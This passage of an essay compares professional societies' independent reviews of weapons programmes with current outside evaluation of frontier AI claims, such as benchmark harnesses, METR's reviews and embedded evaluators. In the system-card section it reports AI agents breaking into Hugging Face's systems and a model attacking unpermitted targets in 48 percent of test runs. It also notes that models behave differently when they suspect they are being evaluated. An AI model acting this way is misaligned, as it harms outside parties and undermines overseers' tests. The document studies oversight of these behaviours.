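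The Heritage Foundation favors a bigger defense, and its *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* blamed the current system's weakness on inconsistent priorities and funding under successive administrations and Congresses. In 2022, however, Grego had described 20 years of "fairly unlimited budgets" for the midcourse system. The United States has spent about $400 billion on missile defense since 1957, mostly against long-range missiles, so lack of money is at best a partial explanation.

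The advocates' stronger argument is about the system's purpose. In *Defending America* (2025), Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, was concerned about nuclear coercion by China and Russia. The Pentagon's 2022 policy review likewise called for the existing defense to make an attacker doubt that a strike would succeed. A defense that stops two missiles out of three might create such doubt, but it would not meet the standard Wells set in 2022, assurance that millions of people would not die. Keyworth and Townes had earlier disagreed about whether creating doubt was enough.

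Lamb and colleagues said that the value of a partial defense was outside their scope, yet they concluded at the end of their chapter on the midcourse system that its drawbacks outweighed its potential benefits. The physics of decoys could not establish that, so supporters of missile defense had a fair complaint. The 2003 group had avoided this complaint by making no judgment about deployment.

### What secret information was worth

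| Study | Access to secrets | Government control of the text | Time | Known errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directed-energy weapons, 1987 | Yes | Officials removed detail about countermeasures | Nearly three and a half years, more than six months of it for clearance | Power of chemical lasers understated by a factor of five |
| Boost phase, 2003 | No | None | More than two and a half years | No major changes between the 2003 and 2004 versions |
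| North Korean missiles, 2022 and 2025 | No | None | Three years from first release to corrected version | Two errors in the boost-phase section |

Secrecy delayed the 1987 group's report by about half a year, but writing a long technical report took years anyway. The longest delay in the table came from mistakes in the society's 2022 report, which needed no clearance. Nine reviewers missed them, just as Pake's committee missed an incorrect laser power in the 1987 study. But because the 2022 report used public data, any outsider could redo its calculations, and the society could correct the text without asking permission.

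Government control can delay publication far longer than it did in 1987. In 2010 Congress asked for a study by JASON, a group of scientists with security clearances who advise the government, on how well the defense could tell warheads from decoys. JASON finished that August, but according to Lamb and colleagues, the Missile Defense Agency took seven years to release the unclassified summary. JASON's *MDA Discrimination* (2010) gives its findings publicly but says that in a number of cases the evidence is only in the classified version.

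Two studies of boost-phase defense provide a fairly good test of what access to classified information adds. Congress asked the National Academies to assess whether such a defense was feasible, practical and affordable. Their panel, which could use classified information, reported in 2012 that it was impractical, as the open study of 2003 had concluded. The agreement is weaker evidence because David Barton, a radar expert, served on both panels. Still, agreement is to be expected, since outsiders can use ordinary physics to calculate how long a rocket burns and how far an interceptor can fly in two minutes.

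The 2003 group did less well in assessing the Airborne Laser, whose performance it could not calculate for itself. It assumed that the laser would work as planned, with a range of about 600 kilometers against liquid-fuel missiles. The plan called for 3 megawatts, but the laser that flew produced about one. Somebody with access to the program might have known by 2003 that it was in trouble, though the group said it was taking the plan as given.

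Access to classified information matters most for the midcourse defense, because its effectiveness depends on how well particular radars and heat sensors can tell a warhead from a balloon, and on what North Korea puts on its missiles. Much of this is secret. Thomas recounted that at the 2022 webinar presenting the report, someone asked about the agency's habit of playing down outside studies because their authors had seen nothing classified. Lamb answered that his group had drawn on the 2012 study, whose authors had seen classified material, and on reports by the Pentagon's testers and congressional auditors. By 2025 the 2012 study was 13 years old and could not cover the performance of the new discrimination radar in Alaska. Lamb had to rely on other people's access, and most of their evidence remains closed to his readers, whereas Pake could assure readers in 1987 that no secret information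 would overturn the basic conclusions.

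## Weapons reviews by other professional societies

Scientific societies outside physics have also reviewed weapons, mostly without access to secret documents. The clearest example is the review of the herbicides that the United States sprayed over South Vietnam, because the government refused to give the reviewers the records they most wanted.

### Herbicides in Vietnam

American aircraft began regular spraying in 1962 to strip forest cover and destroy crops that officials thought were feeding the enemy, but they sprayed relatively little until 1966. In June 1966 E. W. Pfeiffer, a zoologist at the University of Montana, asked the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a general scientific society with about 120,000 members, to have experts study the chemicals' effects. The AAAS took three and a half years to act.

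*Matthew Meselson and the United States Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare* (2019), a book chapter from about 1974 that Princeton later put online, describes how the association handled the proposal. The association's Council broadened Pfeiffer's request so much that the resulting committee had almost no instructions. The association's leaders then suggested that the National Academy of Sciences, a government commission or the United Nations do the work. John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, wrote that qualified scientists expected no serious harm. When the association's president asked what this was based on, Foster cited a "consensus of informed opinion" among 50 to 70 people.

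The association finally provided $50,000 for a pilot study in December 1969. By the end of that year American planes had sprayed about 5.5 million acres, more than 90 percent of them since the start of 1966.

It chose Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to run the study. He was hardly neutral, since he had helped organize a petition, signed by some 5,000 scientists, against the use of chemical weapons in Vietnam. In 1963 he had written a classified report on chemical and biological weapons for the government, and he came to think that secrecy had weakened it because so few people could read it. His recruits included John Constable, a Harvard surgeon who had gone to Vietnam expecting to find many children with napalm burns. Constable had found very few and told the newspapers so, which impressed Meselson.

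A four-person team toured South Vietnam for five weeks in August and September 1970. The Army's chemical staff in Saigon had a log of every spray flight by its main aircraft since July 1965, with the date, herbicide, quantity, and map coordinates to the nearest 100 meters. The log was classified Confidential, according to *Background Material Relevant to Presentations at the 1970 Annual Meeting* (Meselson, Westing and Constable, 1971). The American command refused to release the log or an Army study of birth defects, but it lent the team helicopters whose pilots had orders to fly wherever Meselson directed.

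The team could do a lot without the log because dead trees are easy to see from the air. To estimate the total area sprayed, they divided the gallons used by three, since the planes sprayed about three gallons per acre, and concluded that the military had treated roughly a seventh of the country. They estimated that the spraying had covered about half of the coastal mangrove forest and a fifth of the mature hardwood forest. At the mangrove sites they visited on the ground, a single spraying had killed nearly all the plants, and no mangrove seedlings had appeared three years later.

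Their most damaging finding was about the destruction of crops. Constable and Meselson (1971), in *The Ecological Impact of Large Scale Defoliation in Vietnam*, described a valley that the chemical staff had recently sprayed as an enemy food source. Officers told the team that nobody lived there and that the enemy had just opened new fields. The team's aerial photographs, which took no special expertise to make, showed hundreds of dwellings, and fields that had not changed since an Army survey in 1965. Meselson later obtained the Army's own figures, which put the valley's civilian population at 17,000.

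The evidence on health was much weaker. The Army's study, which the team received only after its trip, reported that stillbirths fell from 36.1 per 1,000 live births in the years before heavy spraying to 32.0 afterward. It found no effect of herbicides. Meselson and his colleagues noticed that about two-thirds of these births were in and around Saigon, where there was little or no spraying. Outside the capital area, the rate rose from 32.0 to 38.5.

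That sounds alarming, but they did not claim that herbicides were the cause. Hospitals also received the difficult births from the villages, and records of deformities were almost worthless. One provincial hospital had recorded none among 2,551 births in 1969, although its midwives remembered seeing a fair number. The team also guessed that between 1 and 5 percent of the population had been sprayed directly. If birth defects among those people became ten times as common, the national rate would rise by only

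9 × 1% = 9 percent, or at most 9 × 5% = 45 percent.

Constable and Meselson conceded that their methods could have missed a tenfold increase among the exposed population. To do better, they needed to know who had been exposed, and the spray log was the best way to find out. The log's secrecy therefore greatly limited what they could learn about health but had little effect on their study of the forests.

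On 26 December 1970, four days before the team presented its findings, the White House announced "an orderly, yet rapid, phaseout" of herbicide operations. The team had briefed White House officials about ten days earlier, but the military had already cut back its use of herbicides. The Pentagon had suspended its main herbicide, Agent Orange, in April, after tests showed that one ingredient caused birth defects in laboratory animals. According to Vietnam War Commemoration's *Department of Defense Greatly Restricts Defoliation Operations*, the last defoliation mission flew on 9 May, three months before the team arrived, and only limited crop destruction continued.

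The American ambassador and the military commander in Saigon had also asked Washington for permission to end the crop program. Their telegram was attached to Kissinger (1970), *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, which went to Nixon with a draft press release dated 17 December. In *From Charles and Francis Darwin to Richard Nixon*, Meselson himself attributed the end of the program to the animal tests and the telegram. His commission probably made it harder for the White House to delay, since officials knew that the photographs would soon appear in newspapers.

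Congress ordered a fuller study from the National Academy of Sciences (1974), which had computerized records of the spraying that Meselson's team had lacked. The study also found serious damage and estimated that the destroyed mangroves would take about 100 years to recover. The AAAS had kept more distance from its own study. Meselson and colleagues stated on their title page that the findings belonged to the individual members and not to the association, so readers could not confuse the two, as some did with the 1987 study.

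### The operations researchers judge a debate

Operations researchers use mathematics to compare ways of running complicated activities, such as supply lines or air defenses. The Operations Research Society of America had about 8,000 members when it was asked to examine how experts had behaved in the 1969 Senate debate on Safeguard, a system meant to protect American missile silos from a Soviet attack.

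Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the University of Chicago and a leading supporter of Safeguard, complained about the testimony of opponents such as George Rathjens of MIT. Rathjens had said that about a quarter of the American missiles in silos would survive a Soviet attack without a defense, while Wohlstetter calculated about 5 percent.

One reason they differed was that Wohlstetter expected the Soviets to replace missiles that failed at launch. Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that the attacker aims 1,500 warheads at 1,000 silos, that one warhead in five fails, and that every working warhead destroys its silo. Half the silos receive two warheads and half receive one. If the attacker can't replace failures, the number of silos that survive is

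500 × 0.2² + 500 × 0.2 = 120,

or 12 percent. If he sees the failures in time and sends spares, he has 1,200 working warheads for 1,000 silos and almost none survive. A senator could not have known which assumption was right, and might not have known that there was one.

The society's Council appointed a committee on professional standards, accepted its report in May 1971 and printed it that September. According to *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research*, the report filled an entire 136-page issue of the society's journal, and the guidelines took up 11 of those pages. Much of the rest examined what witnesses had said and written in the missile debate. The committee found that some of the opponents' testimony was "inappropriate, misleading, or factually in error", according to The Harvard Crimson's *ABM Critics Defend Senate Presentation* (1971). Rathjens, the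 physicist Steven Weinberg and Jerome Wiesner, the president of MIT, answered with a 26-page statement that called the report the "most outrageous performance by an American professional society" that they knew of.

Five of the twelve members of the society's Council dissented, partly because they thought the society should not act like a court. In *Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) Goes Political* (1971), the Federation of American Scientists objected that most of the senior people with experience of government weapons, including several former presidential science advisers, had opposed Safeguard. This is a poor answer to a charge of bad arithmetic, and the federation itself opposed the system. *The ABM Issue and the Security of the Nation*, a sympathetic commentary, made a better argument about the society's authority, pointing out that one of its original aims was to set uniform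 standards for a young profession.

The more serious problem was the choice of cases. The society took up a complaint by one participant about his opponents, so it was bound to look hardest for errors on their side. The Pentagon's use of experts also deserved attention, but a complaint about Rathjens would not lead anyone to examine it. *Invoking the Experts* (2019), another chapter from the book on science advisers, describes how Foster cited a government committee's report in support of Safeguard. Sidney Drell, a physicist on that committee, objected that Foster had credited its members with recommendations they never made.

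The physicists' 1987 study was also accused of bias, but a mistake about the power of a laser can be corrected in the next printing. The operations researchers had passed judgment on named colleagues, and a correction would not have undone the damage. Their judgment also came too late to affect the decision, since the Senate had narrowly approved Safeguard two years earlier. *The ORSA Guidelines Report*, a retrospective in one of the profession's journals, called the 1969 debate beneficial because the technical arguments had been fully explored in public for the first time, which is a reasonable defense of the testimony the society had condemned.

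### Doctors and the Home Office

The British Medical Association (BMA) represents doctors in Britain. In 1981 delegates to its annual meeting urged its science board to investigate the medical effects of nuclear weapons and the value of civil defense. According to Wellcome Collection's *Papers concerning BMA Board of Science and Education Reports*, Sir John Stallworthy led the inquiry and invited anyone to submit evidence. Many of the doctors who responded belonged to groups that campaigned against nuclear weapons. The inquiry also held discussions with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for civil defense.

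The panel published its results in early 1983, after 18 months. It found that the Home Office expected far fewer casualties than most other estimators, including the Office of Technology Assessment in Washington. According to Wellcome Collection, the panel estimated that 2 to 3 million people would die of burns alone. It also concluded that the health service could not cope with the casualties from a single one-megaton bomb.

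A casualty estimate depends on how many bombs fall and where, and on how many people each bomb would kill, given the blast, the heat, the radiation and the strength of the houses. The number and location of the bombs is a judgment about an enemy's plans, on which doctors have no special knowledge. Kenneth Clarke, the health minister who replied for the government, concentrated on this. He told Parliament in March 1983 that the BMA's conclusions rested largely on opinions about politics and defense, particularly about the likely scale of an attack (Hansard, 1983). This was a fair point about the total number of deaths, but it did not address whether the Home Office had underestimated the effects of each bomb, which doctors and physicists could check.

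According to Hansard's *The Medical Effects of Nuclear War*, the Home Office's scientists wrote in April to the government's volunteer scientific advisers around the country to explain how much weight to give the BMA's criticisms. In July, Campbell (1983) pointed out in *Life After the Bomb* that the government's objections often contradicted its own earlier reports. In November, The Guardian reported on a private meeting between Home Office advisers and independent doctors and radiation physicists. According to the article, which The Ecologist reprinted, the experts said that the calculations behind civil defense planning had been done "in half an hour on the back of an envelope in 1955".

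The Home Office had already begun to revise its calculations. A minister told Parliament that the detailed work would take several more months, according to Hansard's *Nuclear Bomb Casualties*. In the autumn of 1986, the Home Office published new rules for estimating blast casualties in British houses. Gavin Strang, an opposition member of Parliament who had pursued the subject for years, said that the new rules "fully" vindicated the BMA, according to Hansard (1986). Strang was partisan, and Scientists Against Nuclear Arms, a campaign group, had been criticizing the same figures. Still, the government revised the part of the estimate that the doctors were competent to judge. It also stopped arguing about totals, and by February 1986 a minister was telling the House of Commons that the government did not make detailed estimates of casualties.

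Josephs (1989) writes in *1983 to 1988* that the BMA's representatives endorsed the report and also resolved that the association should take no political stance on nuclear weapons. The physicists' Council took the opposite course four years later. The doctors still drew Clarke's complaint about political opinions, which supports the view that the 1987 report would have drawn such attacks even without the Council's statement.

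### Depleted uranium

Depleted uranium is what remains after engineers extract most of the uranium useful for reactors and bombs. It is very dense and only weakly radioactive, and armies use it in shells that pierce armor. On impact, some of it burns into a fine dust that soldiers can inhale. American and British forces fired such shells in the Gulf War of 1991, and reports followed that NATO had used them in Kosovo. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, then set up a working group on its own initiative, according to its report *The health hazards of depleted uranium munitions Part II* (2002). Unlike the other three bodies, the Royal Society admits only people its fellows elect.

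Few measurements existed of how much dust soldiers inhaled, so the working group estimated exposures for a range of battlefield situations, according to the Royal Society's *The health hazards of depleted uranium munitions* (2001). For each situation, it gave a typical value and a worst case that a soldier was unlikely to exceed, and calculated the radiation risk from both. It then checked the results against death records of people who had worked with uranium, but warned that factory dust might differ from battlefield dust.

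This method gives two answers to whether the shells are dangerous, and people quoted the one they preferred. Pearson's *Depleted uranium soils battlefields* (2002) reported that the group had found virtually no increased risk of death from lung cancer. The Campaign Against Depleted Uranium's *Second Part of the Royal Society Report into DU* emphasized that soldiers who survived a direct hit on their tank could face double the normal risk. Both statements are accurate, because the first describes most soldiers and the second describes a few under the worst assumptions. The second part of the study, published in March 2002, similarly concluded that poisoning posed very low risks to most soldiers' kidneys but might harm a few soldiers with very large intakes.

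The government had little to object to, and a later UK government's *Depleted Uranium* paper listed the study among its sources. This time the complaints came from campaigners, who called the first part inadequate and wanted the Ministry of Defence to stop using the shells until it could prove them safe. Their argument was about who should bear the burden of proof when evidence is thin, which estimates of dust could not settle. The working group invited comments on the first part and discussed the responses in the second. Wood and Canavan had wanted something like this from the physicists in 1987, but before publication.

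### Why computing had no such review

The physicists left software out of their 1987 study. Computer scientists were the obvious people to review it, and one had already started. In May 1985 SDIO invited David Parnas, a software specialist at the University of Victoria in Canada, to join a panel on the computing needed to manage a battle. Parnas wrote in *SDI: A Violation of Professional Responsibility* (1988) that the panel paid $1,000 a day. He resigned within about two months. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*, he was the first scientist known to have resigned from a job with SDIO. He had a security clearance and had advised the Navy's research laboratory since 1972, so officials could not easily dismiss him as an outsider or an opponent of military work.

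Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, published the essays that he had submitted with his resignation. He wrote that his conclusions did not depend on political judgments. His argument starts from a difference between software and other machines. If a bridge can carry 10 tons and 20 tons, an engineer can assume that it will carry 15, but a program that works in two cases may fail in one that lies between them. The number of cases also grows extremely fast. A program that depends on only 30 yes-or-no conditions can face

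2³⁰ ≈ 1.07 billion

combinations, and testing one every second would take 34 years. Programmers in practice fix their errors after people start to use the software. The missile defense would have its first real use in a nuclear war, against targets and countermeasures that nobody had seen in advance, and its programmers would have no time for repairs.

Other computer scientists disagreed. Charles Seitz of Caltech, who stayed on the panel, told the Los Angeles Times that he was not convinced that the system was "either feasible or infeasible". The panel reported in December 1985 that the software was achievable if SDIO designed the defense as loosely connected parts instead of one centrally controlled system. *Statement on SDI* (1985), by the computer scientist John McCarthy, quotes a passage from the magazine *Science* about a controversy within the field. No computing society produced a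 study of the question like the physicists'.

Rebecca Slayton, who studies the history of science and technology, argues in *Arguments that Count* (2013) that physicists and computer scientists argued so differently because they had different "disciplinary repertoires", the codified knowledge and mathematical rules that experts use on a new problem. Physicists had a large shared repertoire. They could treat a laser weapon as a simple, idealized system, apply equations that everyone accepted, and conclude that it was too weak by a factor of 100. Computer scientists were worried about large, complicated systems built by fallible people, and they had no accepted equation for how often such a system would fail. Slayton wrote in *Disciplining Technopolitics* that they persuaded people mainly by appealing to common sense.

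She also found that when computer experts warned in the late 1960s that missile defense software could never be tested properly, supporters easily dismissed this as pessimism. By the 1980s the field had more authority, according to R&D World's *Who Speaks for Science?*, which reports on one of her talks. Parnas therefore got a hearing that his predecessors had not, but he still had no numerical estimate to compare with the physicists' factors of ten.

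The 1987 study gives some support to her explanation, because it was strongest on the power gaps, which the study group could calculate, and weakest on the timeline, for which the group had no formula. A computing society's whole report would have had to address questions like the timeline.

But the lack of equations can't be the whole explanation. The Office of Technology Assessment reviewed the software in its 1988 report. Reasoning from experience with other large programs, it concluded that there was a significant chance of catastrophic failure the first time anyone used the system in a war. A computing society could have done the same, though it would have needed money, access, and a governing body willing to publish a divided opinion. The physicists had spent more than a year obtaining money and access, and SDIO already had its own computing panel.

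### The five reviews side by side

| Review | Who asked | Access | What the reviewers did | Main finding | How government reacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbicides in Vietnam, AAAS, 1970 | A member, Pfeiffer; the association agreed after three and a half years | Helicopters and housing, but no spray log | Flew over sprayed areas, took samples, studied birth records | Severe damage to forests and civilian crops; effects on births unproven | White House announced a phase-out days before the findings came out, for several reasons |
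| Safeguard debate, Operations Research Society of America, 1971 | Wohlstetter, a participant in the debate | Testimony and papers from the debate | Judged the experts' arguments and wrote guidelines | Opponents' testimony was partly misleading or wrong | Little to react to; the Senate had voted in 1969 |
| Nuclear war, BMA, 1983 | Delegates to the association's annual meeting | Public evidence and talks with the Home Office | Took evidence and estimated casualties | Official estimates were too low; the health service could not cope | Called the conclusions political; published new blast rules in 1986 |
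| Depleted uranium, Royal Society, 2001 and 2002 | The society | Published data, with few measurements | Modeled typical and worst-case exposures | Very low risks for most soldiers, significant ones for a few | Cited the study |
| Directed-energy weapons, American Physical Society, 1987 | The society's Council | Secret documents and briefings, in return for a government check of the text | Compared the best test results with what missile defense needed | Every candidate weapon fell far short; a decade or more of research before a decision | SDIO praised the chapters and disputed the conclusions |

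## How claims about frontier AI are checked now

Frontier AI companies make several kinds of claims about their models, and outsiders need different things to check each kind. Anyone with access to the model and the test can check a test score by rerunning the test. Checking how much research a model does inside the company that built it requires records that only the company has. Checking a mathematical proof takes a mathematician or a proof-checking program. Checking a safety rating takes the company's evidence and a judgment about how much risk is acceptable. The physicists in the 1987 study faced a similar range, since they could look up laser power but had to guess the timeline.

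### A test score and the software around it

ARC Prize, a foundation that designs tests of reasoning, runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple two-dimensional games without instructions. The player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games, and a model scores well if it needs few moves compared with the roughly 500 members of the public who tried them first.

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for it, 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9 percent with another. The difference came mostly from the harness, which is the software that shows the model each game and passes back its moves. The standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model remembers only the notes it writes down. The other harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models,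 which keep the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condense the history when it gets too long. With that harness, Astra scored 96.7 percent even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than its score at full effort with the standard harness.

OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3 percent on the public games with the standard harness and 38.3 percent when OpenAI turned on the same two features. OpenAI argued that these settings match what its customers use. ARC Prize replied in effect that both scores are useful. It wants one common setup to compare companies fairly, and it thinks a general system should solve the games with that setup. As in the dispute over the excimer laser, the two sides agreed on the measurements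 but disagreed about how to set up the problem.

Some news reports mixed the two setups. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admitted that its own coverage had compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the standard harness. That makes Astra look about 13 times as good. With the same harness, the ratio is

62.7 / 7.8 ≈ 8,

which is still a very large improvement.

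Readers could find the mistake because ARC Prize ran the tests itself, labeled both results and published its testing software. The runs behind the two headline scores cost about $26,000 and $19,000, which a university could afford. Interpreting the scores is harder. ARC Prize pointed out that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the world, and said it was not claiming that Astra had reached human-level general intelligence.

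Test makers are not always independent of the companies they test. Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. When OpenAI announced a record score on it in December 2024, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the problems and could see most of them. Epoch has since withheld some of the problems from OpenAI as a check.

### How much of the research AI does

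In September 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, based on ratings made by Anthropic's own models. To check the figure, an outsider would need the list of tasks, the definition of "leads", and a sample that people had rated independently, all of which are inside the company.

The closest outside check concerns a related question, how fast Anthropic's models are improving. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on it, interviewing about fifteen Anthropic staff and reviewing internal data on test scores, computing power,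 headcount and the use of AI.

METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of an index that Epoch publishes. When METR included models from every developer, the speed-up was 1.4 times. METR suggested that the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to standard tests than its competitors' models. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration but said this was substantially uncertain.

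Anthropic's employees gave a much higher number. In informal polls and interviews, those using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). The two figures could both be roughly right. Suppose that AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half alone. The whole job then goes faster by a factor of

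1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.85.

People may also overrate the help they get. In May, METR (2026) criticized a survey that Anthropic used in an earlier risk report, partly because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had the right to remove any information that was not already public. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the cuts, and it printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers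 how to go faster.

McCandlish's reason is plausible, and the government gave a similar one for cutting detail about countermeasures in 1987. But George Pake told readers that the 1987 cuts were small, while METR said that the cuts to its report covered most of its best evidence. METR also said that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside experts, who can't examine the evidence, might have interpreted it differently.

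### Mathematical results

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument, so readers can check these proofs without trusting OpenAI. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem in the manuscript, which is much less work than checking the whole argument. They also have to judge whether the theorem is new or interesting.

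The manuscripts without Lean proofs need human readers, and OpenAI warned that they could contain errors. If all 722 went to two referees who each spent a week on one, the job would take

722 × 2 / 52 ≈ 28 years

of one person's working time. Lean proofs would reduce this a great deal.

A correct proof doesn't show how the model produced it. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many failed attempts there were, how much computing they took, or how much mathematicians helped, unless OpenAI releases the model or its records. These facts matter most for judging what the system can do.

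### Safety ratings

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a document that describes the tests it ran and rates the risks. Some of the evidence comes from tests that the company designed, ran and scored itself. For example, OpenAI built one after a July incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model attacks targets it has no permission to touch. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards OpenAI adds for customers, did so 48 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

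That looks like a real improvement, but the significance of a score of zero depends on the number of trials. Zero failures in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent. A model may also behave better when it suspects a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) notes that Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that a model's awareness of being evaluated affects its behavior.

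Anthropic puts some of its ratings in separate risk reports and asks METR to review them. In May, METR found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks from automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the next report, published in August. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

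METR could also compare the public report with a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic said its central estimate, just under two, was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the review, saying that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

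The public statement was not false. But a rating turns an uncertain estimate into a yes or no, and a company that sets the threshold, makes the estimate and chooses the wording has a lot of freedom when the estimate is this close to the threshold. An outsider with only the public report would not have known how close they were.

### From reading documents to working inside

METR's access at Anthropic has grown quickly. For a pilot review in October 2025, Anthropic supplied internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees, according to METR (2025). For reviews in early 2026, Anthropic also let METR read the passages removed from the public versions and judge whether the removals were justified. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR had access to several companies' most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. METR then wrote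 each company a private report, and the company approved which non-public facts METR could publish.

Readers sometimes lost little under these terms. OpenAI reviewed METR's report on GPT-5 in 2025 before publication. Sato, a METR employee, wrote in an online comment that the cuts were details of a checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report, and that none had affected the conclusions or the tone.

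According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR does not accept payment for its company assessments, including its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, although companies give it access and free use of their models. METR published that investigation on 26 August 2026, four weeks after setting out the questions that an outside investigation of such an incident should answer and the access it might require.

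In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators, known as embedded evaluators, work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access" at his company too. The negotiations were difficult, and Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

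In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced the first arrangement, which is with METR. Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly without revealing what was removed. Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of the August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

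OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which involves four organizations. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, and Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will assess the quality of OpenAI's own safety tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor training.

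| Evaluator and company | Staff and time | Limits on access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, study of acceleration | About 2.5 full-time people, 11 weeks | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Anthropic could remove any non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic, embedded | Six people | No customer data, legally privileged material or model design | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly |
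| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models and records | Redactions; findings from staff conversations need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models and selected tests | Redactions; nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not fixed publicly | Training runs and model internals | Writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will also publish findings |

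Transluce published its conditions in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It will take no payment, and OpenAI will cover computing costs. OpenAI must approve individual staff members and can refuse requests for more access, but Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Transluce can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the complete findings. Transluce said its access was not comparable to an employee's.

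The rule about models used only inside OpenAI matters because a company may use its most capable system internally for months before releasing it. Transluce will have access to at least one such model but can publish results only for released ones. The board committee will therefore know things the public won't, much as members of Congress with security clearances could read the chapters the Pentagon kept out of the Office of Technology Assessment's 1988 report.

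If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something important in conversation, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This rule has another parallel in the 1987 study, in which the physicists replaced secret figures with their own calculations.

Critics compared all this with Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, she said, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with anyone not on an approved list. OpenAI answered that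 evaluators could ask to add people to the list, that no standards existed yet for this kind of work, and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Transluce will nevertheless describe its conditions using the AI Evaluator Forum's published standard for the minimum that evaluators need.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organizations but agreed that the terms fell short of the promise. He thought Goodfire's role looked like contract work, and relayed a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which counts somewhat in its favor. In all these arrangements the company chooses its evaluators, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be tactful. METR's November reviews show that an evaluator can still publish conclusions its host would not have written.

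### Governments, auditors and international panels

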